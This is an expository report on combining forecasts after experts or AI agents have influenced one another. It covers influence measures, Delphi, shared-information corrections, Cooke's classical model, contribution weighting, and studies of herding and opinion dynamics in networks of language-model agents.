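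Teams could also be wrong together. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. Forecasters lowered their probabilities as the months passed quietly, until a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer that December. Trained teams scored 1.44, about the same as a constant forecast of 15%, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to 19%. One question is weak evidence, but Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, found a similar tendency across the project's data. Teammates who could see one another's forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters from different teams.

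### Influence, skill and shared news

Mellers and colleagues counted comments inside the teams but did not measure who influenced whom. People who commented more were more accurate (comment counts correlated with Brier scores, where lower is better, at −0.19 and −0.22 in the two years). In Becker and colleagues' chat experiment, how much people wrote had almost no relation to their accuracy. If talkative members did sway their tournament teams, they were probably slightly better qualified to do so than the talkative members of the chat groups. Ungar and colleagues suggest that writing online at different times reduces the influence of senior or vocal members, but they had no face-to-face teams for comparison.

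Even with a complete record of who moved toward whom, we could not be sure why they moved. Suppose a company announces a product recall, a well-known analyst cuts her forecast within the hour, and 30 others cut theirs the next morning. They may have copied her, or they may have responded to the same announcement more slowly. They may also have followed her because she has usually been right, in which case her pull improves the forecast.

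The last possibility is realistic in geopolitical forecasting, where skill lasts. Mellers and colleagues put the most accurate 2% of first-year forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. In the second year, superforecasters scored 0.07 in the last week of a question, better than the 0.16 of ordinary teams, and showed no sign of falling back toward the average. Some of this lead came from working in elite teams and from effort, since superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question and members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Still, a forecaster's past record was much more informative here than in the laboratory tasks.

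People's judgments of one another are a less reliable guide. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, examined people's ratings of forecasters' written explanations during the tournament. Forecasters whose explanations were rated highly tended to be accurate (a correlation of 0.40), but the rating of a single explanation was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the forecast attached to it (0.07). Raters favoured long explanations, although length was essentially unrelated to accuracy. A forecaster who writes at length could therefore win followers on a question without knowing more about it.

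Overlap between forecasts does not reveal influence either, because two forecasters can overlap when one persuades the other or when both read the same newspaper. The *Partial Information Framework* (2015) estimates how much information 100 of the project's forecasters had in common. Those in teams were slightly better informed on average than those working alone, and superforecasters were better informed still, so their information also overlapped more with other people's. Beaumaster and Schrater's figure for shared errors also does not separate persuasion from shared sources.

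Looking for forecasts that cluster around a displayed number has a similar weakness, because a person who agrees with the number enters the same forecast as one who copies it. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for this clustering on Metaculus, a public forecasting site that shows users the median forecast. It found little sign of herding, and no increase in herding as more people forecast, although users tended to predict the median itself.

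Random assignment separates these explanations, but only for whatever the experimenter randomizes. Estimize randomly hid the whole set of forecasts, so the difference between the blind and full-page averages comes from seeing the page, not from news or skill. In the pilot, many users revised within ten minutes, which left little time for news to arrive between their two forecasts. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to teams, which shows the effect of being on a team but not which member caused it. Only laboratory studies such as the star experiment randomly assigned people to the central position.

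The field evidence on prominent individuals is therefore observational, and uses the share price as a rough control for news. A forecasting site could test their influence directly by hiding only its most-viewed users' forecasts from a random half of visitors, while still showing the other forecasts and the consensus. The consensus would have to exclude the hidden forecasts, or they would still influence these visitors through the average.

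## How should forecasts be combined after experts have talked?

Estimize could hide its users' forecasts from one another because it controlled the page that displayed them. Most people who commission forecasts can't keep forecasters from learning each other's views. For example, a finance ministry may ask five economists for a growth forecast a week after all five attended the same seminar, and it will usually average their answers as if they were independent.

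### Averaging numbers that are already averages

*Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2026) calculates how much accuracy is lost when experts share forecasts before a decision-maker averages them. In the model, the experts' initial forecasts are unbiased and equally accurate, and any two experts' errors have the same correlation, ρ. Each expert sees their neighbours' forecasts once and reports the mean of those and their own. A decision-maker who does not know who spoke to whom then averages the reports. Each report is the best the expert could make from the forecasts they saw, but the decision-maker's average loses accuracy because it counts some initial forecasts more heavily than others.

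Suppose three experts first forecast 1, 3 and 5, with a mean of 3. The middle expert talks to both of the others, who do not talk to each other.

| Middle expert's first forecast | Middle expert's report | Other two reports | Mean of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 and 4 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 and 4 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 and 2 | 2.67 |

The middle expert has seen all three forecasts and so reports 3 every time. Each of the others has seen only their own forecast and the middle expert's. The decision-maker's average therefore gives the middle expert's first forecast 4/9 of the weight and each of the other two 5/18.

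Fernandes measures the loss with a statistic called *Q*:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{m_{ij}}{d_i\,d_j}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of forecasts that expert *i* has seen, and $m_{ij}$ is the number that experts *i* and *j* have both seen. *Q* equals the sum of the squared weights on the first forecasts, so 1/*Q* is the effective number of forecasters. *Q* is high when many reports draw on the same few forecasts. In the three-expert example it is 0.352, compared with 0.333 for the plain mean of the first forecasts. If each expert's error has variance σ², the variance of the decision-maker's average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)*Q*].

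*Q* is never below 1/*n*, and it equals 1/*n* whenever all the experts have the same number of links, whether each talks to two colleagues or to everybody. Among large networks with just enough links to connect everyone, the star has the highest *Q*, approaching one quarter. If errors are independent, 100 experts in a star are worth about four. Fernandes finds that the best size for a star is 15 people, but by the formula, their effective number is only 4.1. A sixteenth expert adds nothing, and a panel of 100 is slightly worse.

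The loss is smaller when the experts' errors are more correlated, because there is less independent information to lose. With 100 experts in a star, the variance is 91% higher than that of the plain mean of first forecasts when ρ is 0.2, 24% higher when it is 0.5 and 6% higher when it is 0.8. Dividing the panel also helps, because no single person reaches everyone. Five separate stars of 20 people are about as accurate as 21 independent forecasters.

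These theorems assume unbiased experts who talk once, and Fernandes does not test the results on real panels. Experts who talk for longer or share a bias can lose more.

### What a consensus hides

A decision-maker who knows the network and the averaging rule can sometimes recover the experts' first forecasts from their reports. In the three-expert example, the middle expert's first forecast equals twice the sum of the other two reports minus three times that expert's own report. In the first row of the table, that is 2 × 7 − 3 × 3 = 5. Fernandes notes that this works only when the equations that turn first forecasts into reports have a unique solution. Small errors in the reports can also become larger errors in the recovered forecast. If the two outer reports are each 0.1 too high and the middle one is 0.1 too low, the recovered forecast is off by 0.7.

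Once the experts have reached a consensus, even exact knowledge of the network isn't enough to recover the plain mean of their first forecasts. The five economists in the star settled at 2.77%. They would reach that number if the central member started at 4.0% and the others at 2.0%, for a plain mean of 2.4%. They would also reach it if the central member started at 2.0% and the others at 3.25%, for a plain mean of 3.0%. In both cases the ministry would see 2.77% five times and could not tell whether the central member had pulled the group up or down, because the influence shares give only one equation for the five unknown first forecasts.

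The remedy is to record each expert's first forecast before anyone talks. Da and Huang's experiment on Estimize is evidence that the mean of such forecasts is often more accurate than the mean of forecasts made after seeing other people's. But using only the first forecasts discards whatever people learn from one another, which seems to have been valuable in the Good Judgment Project's teams. An organiser who keeps both the first and the revised forecasts can score the mean of each as outcomes become known and see which is more accurate for that panel.

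Comparing the forecasts made before and after a discussion can also quickly show whether it brought in new information. Averaging can't take a group outside the range of its first forecasts, so if economists who began between 2% and 4% all end at 1.5%, they have either learned something or made a new mistake together.

### Estimating who moved the group

An organiser who has both sets of forecasts can also estimate influence shares. Each past question that ended in a consensus gives one equation. If the shares stay constant, estimating them for a panel of *n* people takes at least *n* − 1 such questions. For 35 economists who forecast once a quarter, that is eight and a half years, and any noise makes it longer.

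The problem is much easier if we assume that everyone except the chair has the same share. Among the five economists, the chair started at 4.0%, the others at 2.0% and the group ended at 2.77%, so the chair's share is 0.77/2, or about 38%. We can estimate the share from one question, but only poorly, because news that arrives during the discussion also moves forecasts. Strong growth figures released on the day of the meeting, for example, will make an optimistic chair appear more influential than they are. Averaging the estimate over many questions removes this error unless the chair usually hears the news first.

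An organiser who has the experts' first forecasts can remove the central forecaster's pull by averaging them, without knowing each expert's share of influence. Those shares help in deciding whether to change how the panel works. For example, if a chair has 38% of the influence but an ordinary forecasting record, that is a reason to collect forecasts privately.

### Exchanging numbers anonymously

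The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, lets panel members learn from one another without anyone having a central position. Members answer anonymously, see a facilitator's summary of the answers, and answer again. The summary typically gives the median and the spread, and sometimes the reasons of people whose answers were far from the middle. After two or more rounds, the facilitator uses the median or mean of the final answers as the group's forecast.

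Everyone sees the same summary, which limits how much influence one person can gain. Suppose the facilitator shows the mean, and member *i* keeps a fraction $k_i$ of the weight on their own forecast and gives the rest to the mean. After one round, the weight of that member's first forecast in the group's mean is

$$\frac{1 + k_i - \bar{k}}{n}$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average of these fractions over the panel. If everyone is equally firm, every weight is 1/*n* and the group's mean doesn't move. If one member of a panel of 20 refuses to move and the others go halfway, the firm member's weight rises from 5% to 7.4%. The central member of a 20-person star would have 48% after one round of equal-neighbour averaging.

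A member who refuses to move can still gain influence over time. In the same panel, the firm member's weight reaches 12% after three rounds and would keep rising, which is a reason to stop early. In the early Delphi tests, panelists who kept their estimates tended to be more accurate than those who changed them, so some of this extra influence may be deserved. Anonymity prevents people from deferring to a senior colleague, but it also hides who has a good record. The procedure does not correct errors that the whole panel shares.

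### Correcting for information everyone has

If forecasters all rely on the same published statistic, their mean gives that statistic too much weight even if they have never spoken. Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, correct for this by asking each person for their own forecast and a guess at the average of everyone else's.

Suppose growth will be 3%. A published statistic points to 2%, and forecasters' private information averages 3%. Each forecaster's private information is as good as the statistic, so they weight the two equally and their forecasts average 2.5%. When they guess what others will forecast, they know that the statistic makes up half of each forecast. The other half is private information they can't see, and their best estimate of it is their own forecast. Their guesses therefore average halfway between 2% and 2.5%, or 2.25%.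 The guesses are closer to the statistic than the forecasts are, so moving the average forecast away from the average guess corrects it in the right direction.

If $\bar{f}$ is the average forecast and $\bar{g}$ the average guess, Palley and Soll's simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds the gap $\bar{f} - \bar{g}$ to the average forecast once, giving $2\bar{f} - \bar{g}$, or 2.75%. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) adds it twice, giving $3\bar{f} - 2\bar{g}$, or 3%. The ideal multiple of the gap is one divided by *pw*, where *p* is the proportion of people with private information and *w* is the weight they give it. An organiser rarely knows either number, but both are at most one, so the ideal multiple is at least one and the minimal pivot should not overshoot in a large crowd. Rilling proves that two is the largest multiple that does no worse, on average, than the plain mean, whatever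 *p* and *w* are.

The same arithmetic can undo a central forecaster's pull if the outer members know how the others revised their forecasts, which is a strong condition. After one round in the star, each of the four outer economists has averaged their own 2.0% with the central member's 4.0% and forecasts 3.0%. Knowing that the others did the same, each guesses that the others' forecasts lie halfway between 4.0% and 3.0%, at 3.5%. Rilling's formula then gives 3 × 3.0 − 2 × 3.5 = 2.0%, their original forecast. The correction would fail in the experiment with 40-person stars, where participants didn't know that the "average" on their screens was one person's answer. It also fails after a consensus, because guesses then match forecasts and the gap is zero.

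Rilling compared seven methods on data from twelve experiments, in which between 46 and 165 people judged calories, grocery prices, biased coins, basketball games or general-knowledge questions. Both corrections beat the plain mean in all twelve, and Rilling's was the best of the seven methods in eight. The typical error fell by about 9% for calories and 30% for one set of coin questions. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the minimal pivot helped most when the true probability of heads was near one half and less near 0 or 1. Palley's earlier dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (2016), also reports gains in one controlled experiment and two with real-world questions. None of the evidence comes from small panels of professional economists, where one careless guess could change the correction considerably.

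### When the median helps

The median protects a group from an extreme forecast. The mean of the estimates 50, 60, 70, 80 and 240 is 100, and the median is 70. The median would still be 70 if the largest estimate were 2,400.

Taking the median does not undo influence that has already spread. After one round in the star, the economists forecast 2.4%, 3.0%, 3.0%, 3.0% and 3.0%. Their median is 3.0%, which is further from the original mean than the 2.88% the ministry gets by averaging. The median should therefore come from the first forecasts, before most members have adopted the central member's view.

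The median is not always more accurate than the mean. In Rilling's twelve data sets, the median was less accurate in ten and more accurate in only one. Karvetski and colleagues found that the median was generally more accurate than the mean in the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. Economic panels seem to fall in between, since the median and the mean were each closer to the outcome about equally often in the Philadelphia Fed's survey. The median is a sensible default when one forecaster may have misread the question or mistyped a number.

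### Weighting by track record

Suppose three forecasters have independent errors with variances of 1, 2 and 4. The ideal weights, again proportional to one divided by the variance, are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and they give the combined forecast a variance of (16 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 4)/49 = 0.57. Equal weights give (1 + 2 + 4)/9 = 0.78. If the organiser ranks the forecasters backwards and so reverses the ideal weights, the variance is (1 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 16 × 4)/49 = 1.49. Compared with equal weights, the reversed weights raise the variance by more than three times as much as the ideal weights lower it.

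An organiser has to estimate the variances from past errors, and the estimates are noisy. With ten past questions, weights based on estimated variances would give these three forecasters a combined variance of roughly 0.65, still clearly better than equal weights, because the three differ a great deal in accuracy. If two forecasters have typical errors of 1 and 1.2 points, ideal weights lower the variance by only 3%, and the organiser needs about 28 past questions before estimated weights do as well as equal ones. With quarterly forecasts, that takes seven years, and neither forecaster's accuracy can change in that time.

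Forecasting researchers call the strong performance of equal weights the forecast combination puzzle. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) explains that when forecasters' error variances differ, some unequal weights always give a lower variance than equal weights, but equal weights don't have to be estimated. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) raises the same estimation problem for forecasts of stock-market returns.

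Better software has made it easier to beat a plain average of forecasts, but trained combinations still often lose to it. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two forecasting methods, and the network beat their plain average in about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the data set. Equal weights do sometimes lose clearly. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) combined a seasonal and a shorter-range weather forecast to predict the first hard freeze of the season, and equal weights did worse than most of the alternatives.

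### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Cooke's classical model measures skill without waiting for a track record. The analyst asks experts seed questions, which are about quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows and they don't. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. Over many questions, 5% of the answers should fall below a good expert's ranges, 45% between the lower end and the median, 45% between the median and the upper end, and 5% above.

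An expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone whose ranges were right would do at least as badly by chance. If the answers to ten seed questions fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the expert's four bands, the score is 0.83. An overconfident expert whose bands contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 answers scores 0.0018. The analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy score by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, to reward experts who are informative as well as accurate. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Because accuracy scores can differ this much, one or two experts often receive most of the weight.

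Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They won because they gave narrower ranges, as their statistical accuracy was slightly lower (0.43 against 0.54). Whether the experts had met as a group or answered individually mattered less than how good the best expert was.

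For single-number forecasts, much of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and combining them, even with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues compared three methods on 570 forecasts. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as a performance-weighted combination of their full distributions, and 1.46 times as large as an equally weighted combination. Performance weighting therefore reduced errors by a factor of only about 1.13, and this may overstate its benefit because the weights seem to come from the same questions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200 even with equal weights.

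The weights can be unstable. For a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these calculations, and seven of them ranged from no weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their test supports the method, not any particular set of weights. They also estimate that in about a fifth of the studies the differences between experts could be noise, in which case equal weights would be as good.

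Related seed questions make this worse. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the score treats each question as separate evidence. If an unexpected recession lowers growth in six countries, an expert who missed the recession appears to have made six mistakes. In simulations with related questions, a test meant to reject 5% of good experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, including one on oil markets and economic growth, 18 to 21 seed questions held about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo also recalculated the weights in 45 published studies, assuming a similar or smaller overlap between questions. In 29% to 44% of those studies, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts.

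The model has also been useful for combining the answers of several language models, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026). In that paper, equal weights were competitive when all the language models were strong, but did badly when some were unreliable.

### Rewarding people who improve the group

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) measures a person's contribution as the change in the group's score when that person's forecast is included. The score for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 to 100, and a forecast of 50% earns 75. Suppose three people give an event chances of 50%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. The group's mean of 60% scores 84. Without the third person, the mean would have been 50% and scored 75, so that person contributes 9 points. Each of the others contributes −3.75.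 The organiser averages each person's contributions over past questions, drops everyone whose average is negative, and weights the rest in proportion to their averages.

If all three had said 80%, they would all have had good scores, but none would have contributed anything, because removing any one of them would not have changed the group forecast. This is the main difference from weighting people by their own past scores, which rewards agreement on easy questions. The organiser must therefore measure contributions from people's first forecasts, before they reach a consensus.

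Budescu and Chen tested the method on 104 current events, using 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten. They left out one event at a time and set the weights from the others.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 88.3 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 86.5 |
| Equal weights, all 420 people | 83.7 |
| Weights based on people's own past scores | 77.4 |

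Contribution weights removed 28% of the gap between the equally weighted forecast and a perfect score. Most of that improvement came from choosing whom to include. Weights based on people's own scores did worse than equal weights.

Contribution weights, updated as results came in, beat equal weights on 71 of 90 new events and raised the average score from 83.6 to 87.9. Budescu and Chen report a 39% improvement, although the formula from their first test gives about 26% for these averages. The exception was economics, where the average score on 16 events fell from 83.7 to 78.6.

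They then tested contribution weights on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2011. For inflation, the weights raised the average score from 57.9 to 61.0. For growth, the score rose only from 53.4 to 54.5, below the 57.2 that someone would have scored by giving every outcome the same probability. Weights cannot add knowledge that the panel lacks. Skill also depended on the subject, as 41% of forecasters contributed positively for one quantity but not the other. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied contribution weights to several years of a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

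### Using past accuracy and current forecasts together

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, propose a method for weighting forecasters who have short track records. It starts with weights based on past performance, then shifts weight away from people whose current forecasts are far from the group's. It outperformed the leading alternatives on Walmart sales and on the Philadelphia Fed's survey, where forecasters join and leave over time.

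After a panel has talked, however, distance from the group can be a misleading signal. After one round in the star, the central member forecasts 2.4% and the other four forecast 3.0%. The 2.4% is the outlier, but it is the only forecast that contains all five economists' information. A method that gives outliers less weight would discount it most, which would strengthen the pull of the central member's first view. Applied to the first forecasts, which were 4.0% from the central member and 2.0% from the other four, the same method would reduce that pull. Su and colleagues also point out that an unusual forecast may reflect valuable private information, so they keep past performance in the formula.

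### Choosing forecasters by their reasoning

An organiser may have written explanations but no scores. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model check each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past cases to work out how often an event happens, or reducing a complex situation to a single cause. They combined the results into one score, using data from the tournament's previous season to weight each pattern.

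A forecaster's average reasoning score had a correlation of 0.55 with their accuracy in the same season, compared with 0.70 for their accuracy in the previous season. The reasoning score was the best available predictor of a single forecast's accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.16.

Karvetski and colleagues then took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept the best 20 or 10 by each measure. Choosing forecasters by past accuracy or average reasoning score made the combined forecast more accurate, but choosing individual forecasts by their own reasoning scores hardly helped. The scores were better at identifying weak reasoning than at separating good from excellent, and the median already ignores many weak forecasts, so gains were harder to find with the median than with the mean.

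The method is cheap, at about $400 for 55,463 explanations, and it needs no past results for the forecasters. But the version that improved the group's forecast averaged each person's score over at least five explanations, so it will not help much with a panel that meets once. People also wrote these explanations while the tournament was scoring only their forecasts. Forecasters who knew that the wording affected their weight could learn to write explanations that score well.

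### Which method suits which panel

The choice depends mostly on what the organiser collected before the discussion and how much evidence there is about each person's skill.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The panel has not talked yet, and there are few past results | Mean of private first forecasts, then a Delphi exchange | Keep both sets of forecasts |
| One forecast may be wildly wrong | Median of the first forecasts | Take it before people influence one another |
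| A large group relies on the same public information | Palley and Soll's correction | Ask for both numbers before the discussion |
| Experts have talked once, and the organiser knows who heard whom | Work back to the first forecasts | Exact reports and a known averaging rule |
| Only a consensus remains | Treat it as a few opinions at most if one member was central | None of the methods can restore the first forecasts |
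| Experts have no past results but time for a test | Cooke's model | Ten or more seed questions that are not closely related |
| Many past questions, with large differences in skill | Contribution weights | Score first forecasts, separately for each subject |
| Several written explanations from each person | Leave out the forecasters with the weakest reasoning | People are not writing to please the scorer |
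| A short record, or small differences in skill | Equal weights | Forecasts made independently |

An organiser can move gradually from one weighting method to another. A new panel might start with equal weights, then mix in contribution weights at 10% after ten questions and 50% after thirty, checking each time that the mixture would have beaten equal weights on questions not used to set it. A panel forecasting quarterly growth would take seven and a half years to reach thirty questions, so recording independent first forecasts is likely to matter sooner than any choice of weights.

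## Do networks of AI agents show the same pull?

Language models now forecast in groups, where each agent (a model that exchanges messages and acts on them) reads the others' answers and then revises its own. The averaging models describe these groups only partly. Agents move toward the messages they read, as people do, but many also drift toward an answer that their underlying model tends to give, whatever the group's first forecasts were. When this drift is strong, the forecast the group settles on depends little on any agent's first forecast, including the central agent's.

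### Agents that forecast in groups

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) ran groups of three agents on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The agents forecast separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others used three copies of one model. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better.

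| Group | Log loss before reading | Log loss after | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The best-supported gain, from 0.501 to 0.481, is equivalent to raising the probability of the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. With four comparisons, the usual correction would require a P value below 0.0125, so even this gain is tentative. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of one model may make the same errors and so have little useful information to exchange. *Combining Combined Forecasts* implies the same, since averaging gains little when errors are highly correlated.

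*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) uses a similar design, with three agents, two rounds of discussion and 250 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Schneider and Schramm's agents all read one another, so their groups had no central agent. The experiments that control who reads whom mostly use opinions or factual claims instead of forecasts.

### How well the averaging models fit

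Published figures for the fit range from almost nothing to almost perfect, largely because researchers ask the models to predict different things.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which members stay partly attached to their first views, to ten-round discussions of multiple-choice questions. The agents were connected in either a star or a complete network, in which every agent reads every other. Across six language models, R², the share of variation in the agents' stated probabilities that the model explained, was 0.851 to 0.982. When the model was fitted only to the first seven rounds and used to predict the last three, R² was 0.766 to 0.968.

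In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose diseases from symptoms over five rounds, with each agent reading only one other agent's answers. They scored predictions of the changes between rounds instead of the probabilities themselves, which is a much harder test. If an agent gives 60%, then 61%, then 62%, a rule that predicts no change will match the probabilities closely but explain none of the changes.

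| Model of how agents revise | R² on the runs used for fitting | R² on an unseen run |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 0.12–0.30 | 0.05–0.13 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.30–0.37 | 0.04–0.12 |
| With a hidden anchor | 0.61–0.86 | −0.94 to 0.44 |

The hidden anchor is a fixed answer that keeps attracting an agent regardless of what the others write. Pokharel and Dantu added it because the probability of the correct disease often rose above the highest value any agent had started with, which averaging cannot produce. The extra freedom helps any model fit past data, so the results on unseen runs matter more. On those runs, the anchor clearly helped with Llama 3.1 (0.44 against about 0.05 for the averaging models), made little difference with Qwen3, and made the predictions much worse with gpt-oss-20b.

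The topic also matters. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a language model spend 20 rounds discussing what kind of person a fictional Noah is, and scored the messages with sentiment-analysis software. The DeGroot model's total error ranged from 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3 to 1.10 for Mistral Large. The Friedkin–Johnsen model's ranged from 0.11 to 1.65, with an average susceptibility of 0.82 to 0.98, so the agents held only weakly to their first views. The Friedkin–Johnsen model includes DeGroot's as a special case and would fit the same data at least as well, but He and colleagues fitted it to separate discussions in which the agents also saw their first opinions. The language models had no ready-made view of Noah, which may be why averaging described some of their discussions so well.

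Predictions based on the agents' influence shares were poor on real topics. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, gave 20 agents positions for, against or neutral on subjects such as bitcoin and veganism, and let them exchange messages for 80 rounds. The agents usually agreed in the end, but not on the predicted average. The typical error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prediction put the final opinion in the right one of three categories 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while discussions of veganism drifted in its favour.

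*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control. The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models fitted about equally badly. Adding a pull toward one fixed opinion, the same for all agents, cut the error in the group's mean by up to 88%. In each step, agents gave 60% to 70% of the weight to their own current opinion, 17% to 37% to the fixed opinion, 0.4% to 17% to their neighbours and at most 4% to their first opinion.

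Under those weights, a central agent could account for at most 12% of the group's settled opinion, even if it had all the influence among the first opinions. The weight on current opinions only recirculates what is already in the group, so the settled opinion is an average of the first opinions and the fixed one, in proportion to their weights. Across the nine combinations of model and topic, the first opinions' share ranges from zero for Qwen3 on gun control to 12% for Llama 3.1 on vaccines, or 0.035/(0.035 + 0.261). Probine and colleagues caution that their fixed opinion may partly reflect the prompts and the way they measured opinions.

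### Do agents obey the weights they are given?

Yazici and colleagues wrote the weights into the agents' instructions. Some agents had to keep 80% of the weight on their own opinion and others 60%, and each split the rest equally among its neighbours. The agents' final opinions had an average spread of 0.083 with these weights in the instructions and 0.165 without them.

The agents also converged at close to the speed predicted from their instructed weights. In the DeGroot model, this speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, which is the fraction of the slowest-fading disagreement left after each round. If 20 agents all read one another and each keeps 80% of the weight on its own opinion, this fraction is 0.79 and disagreement halves in about three rounds. Yazici and colleagues compared predicted and actual halving times across 110 experiments and found that the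 two were close.

The instructions therefore predicted how fast the agents agreed but not what they agreed on. Both can be true because a drift shared by every agent moves the whole group without pushing its members apart. So an organiser can see a panel of agents converge at the expected speed and appear to follow its weights, even though its forecast depends little on the weighted average.

### A star of agents

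Abedini and colleagues derive the central agent's influence share for a star in which nobody stays attached to a first view. If the centre keeps a fraction $\alpha_c$ of the weight on its current opinion in each round and the outer agents keep $\alpha_l$, the centre's share is

$$\frac{1-\alpha_l}{(1-\alpha_l)+(1-\alpha_c)}$$

This is the formula that Golub and Jackson's result gives for people, written in terms of the weight each side keeps instead of the weight it gives away.

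| Centre keeps | Outer agents keep | Centre's influence share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% | 17% |

The last row describes a star with no pull, since 17% is the centre's weight in a plain mean of six forecasts. The R² figures from Abedini and colleagues average over stars and complete networks. They support the revision rule behind the formula but don't directly measure an ordinary centre's share.

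Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found that agents answering yes or no tended to keep their answer until disagreement reached a threshold and then switch abruptly, instead of averaging. Gemini 1.5 Flash needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree, while GPT-4o mini switched when only a minority disagreed. An outer agent in a star network sees only the centre's answer, so it faces either no disagreement or 100%. If the thresholds carry over to that case, outer agents running either model would copy the centre.

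A centre can also form when every agent can read every other. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory based on the fact that a model can use only part of a long input. Each source gets a score based on how often a reader sees it and how prominent it is, and a setting called attention width determines how strongly the reader concentrates on the highest scores. With narrow attention, nearly all the weight goes to one prominent agent, whose own attention goes mostly to one other. The effective number of forecasters is then at most eight, however large the group, and it falls toward two as attention narrows further. With very wide attention, the theory reduces to equal-neighbour averaging, and the effective number equals the group's size only if everyone has the same number of links.

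Liu and colleagues propose an adaptive weighting rule as a remedy. Each agent has a penalty that rises when the total weight other agents give it is above one. A higher penalty lowers the weight they give it in the next round. When the penalties settle, every agent receives as much weight as it gives, so all influence shares are equal. In experiments with language models on three benchmarks, the herding appeared and the rule removed it. Because the rule responds to attention and not accuracy, it would also take influence away from an agent that deserved it.

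### The disagreement of October 2026

Two papers from October 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether the shape of an agent network matters. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested eight open models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. In each of 73,080 exchanges, a model with a given stated probability read either another participant's probability or only a request to reconsider, then gave a new probability.

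Dhayalkar calculated the weight on each message from how far the agent moved, much as Becker and colleagues did for people. An agent that moves from 20% down to 10% after reading an estimate of 80% has given the message a negative weight, which the DeGroot model does not allow. Depending on the language model, 5% to 24% of revisions moved away from the message. The weight also depended on wording. Dhayalkar ran simulations with identical networks and starting points and changed only how the messages expressed the figure. With one Qwen model, the final average was 0.61 when the messages sounded hesitant and 0.30 when they sounded certain.

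Dhayalkar then measured how agents revised in each situation and used the results to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks. The DeGroot model's errors in predicting the next step were 1.28 to 4.05 times as large as those of the measured rules. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average. In real groups of 12 agents, switching between networks, including a star, moved the final probability of false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the language model moved it by up to 0.82.

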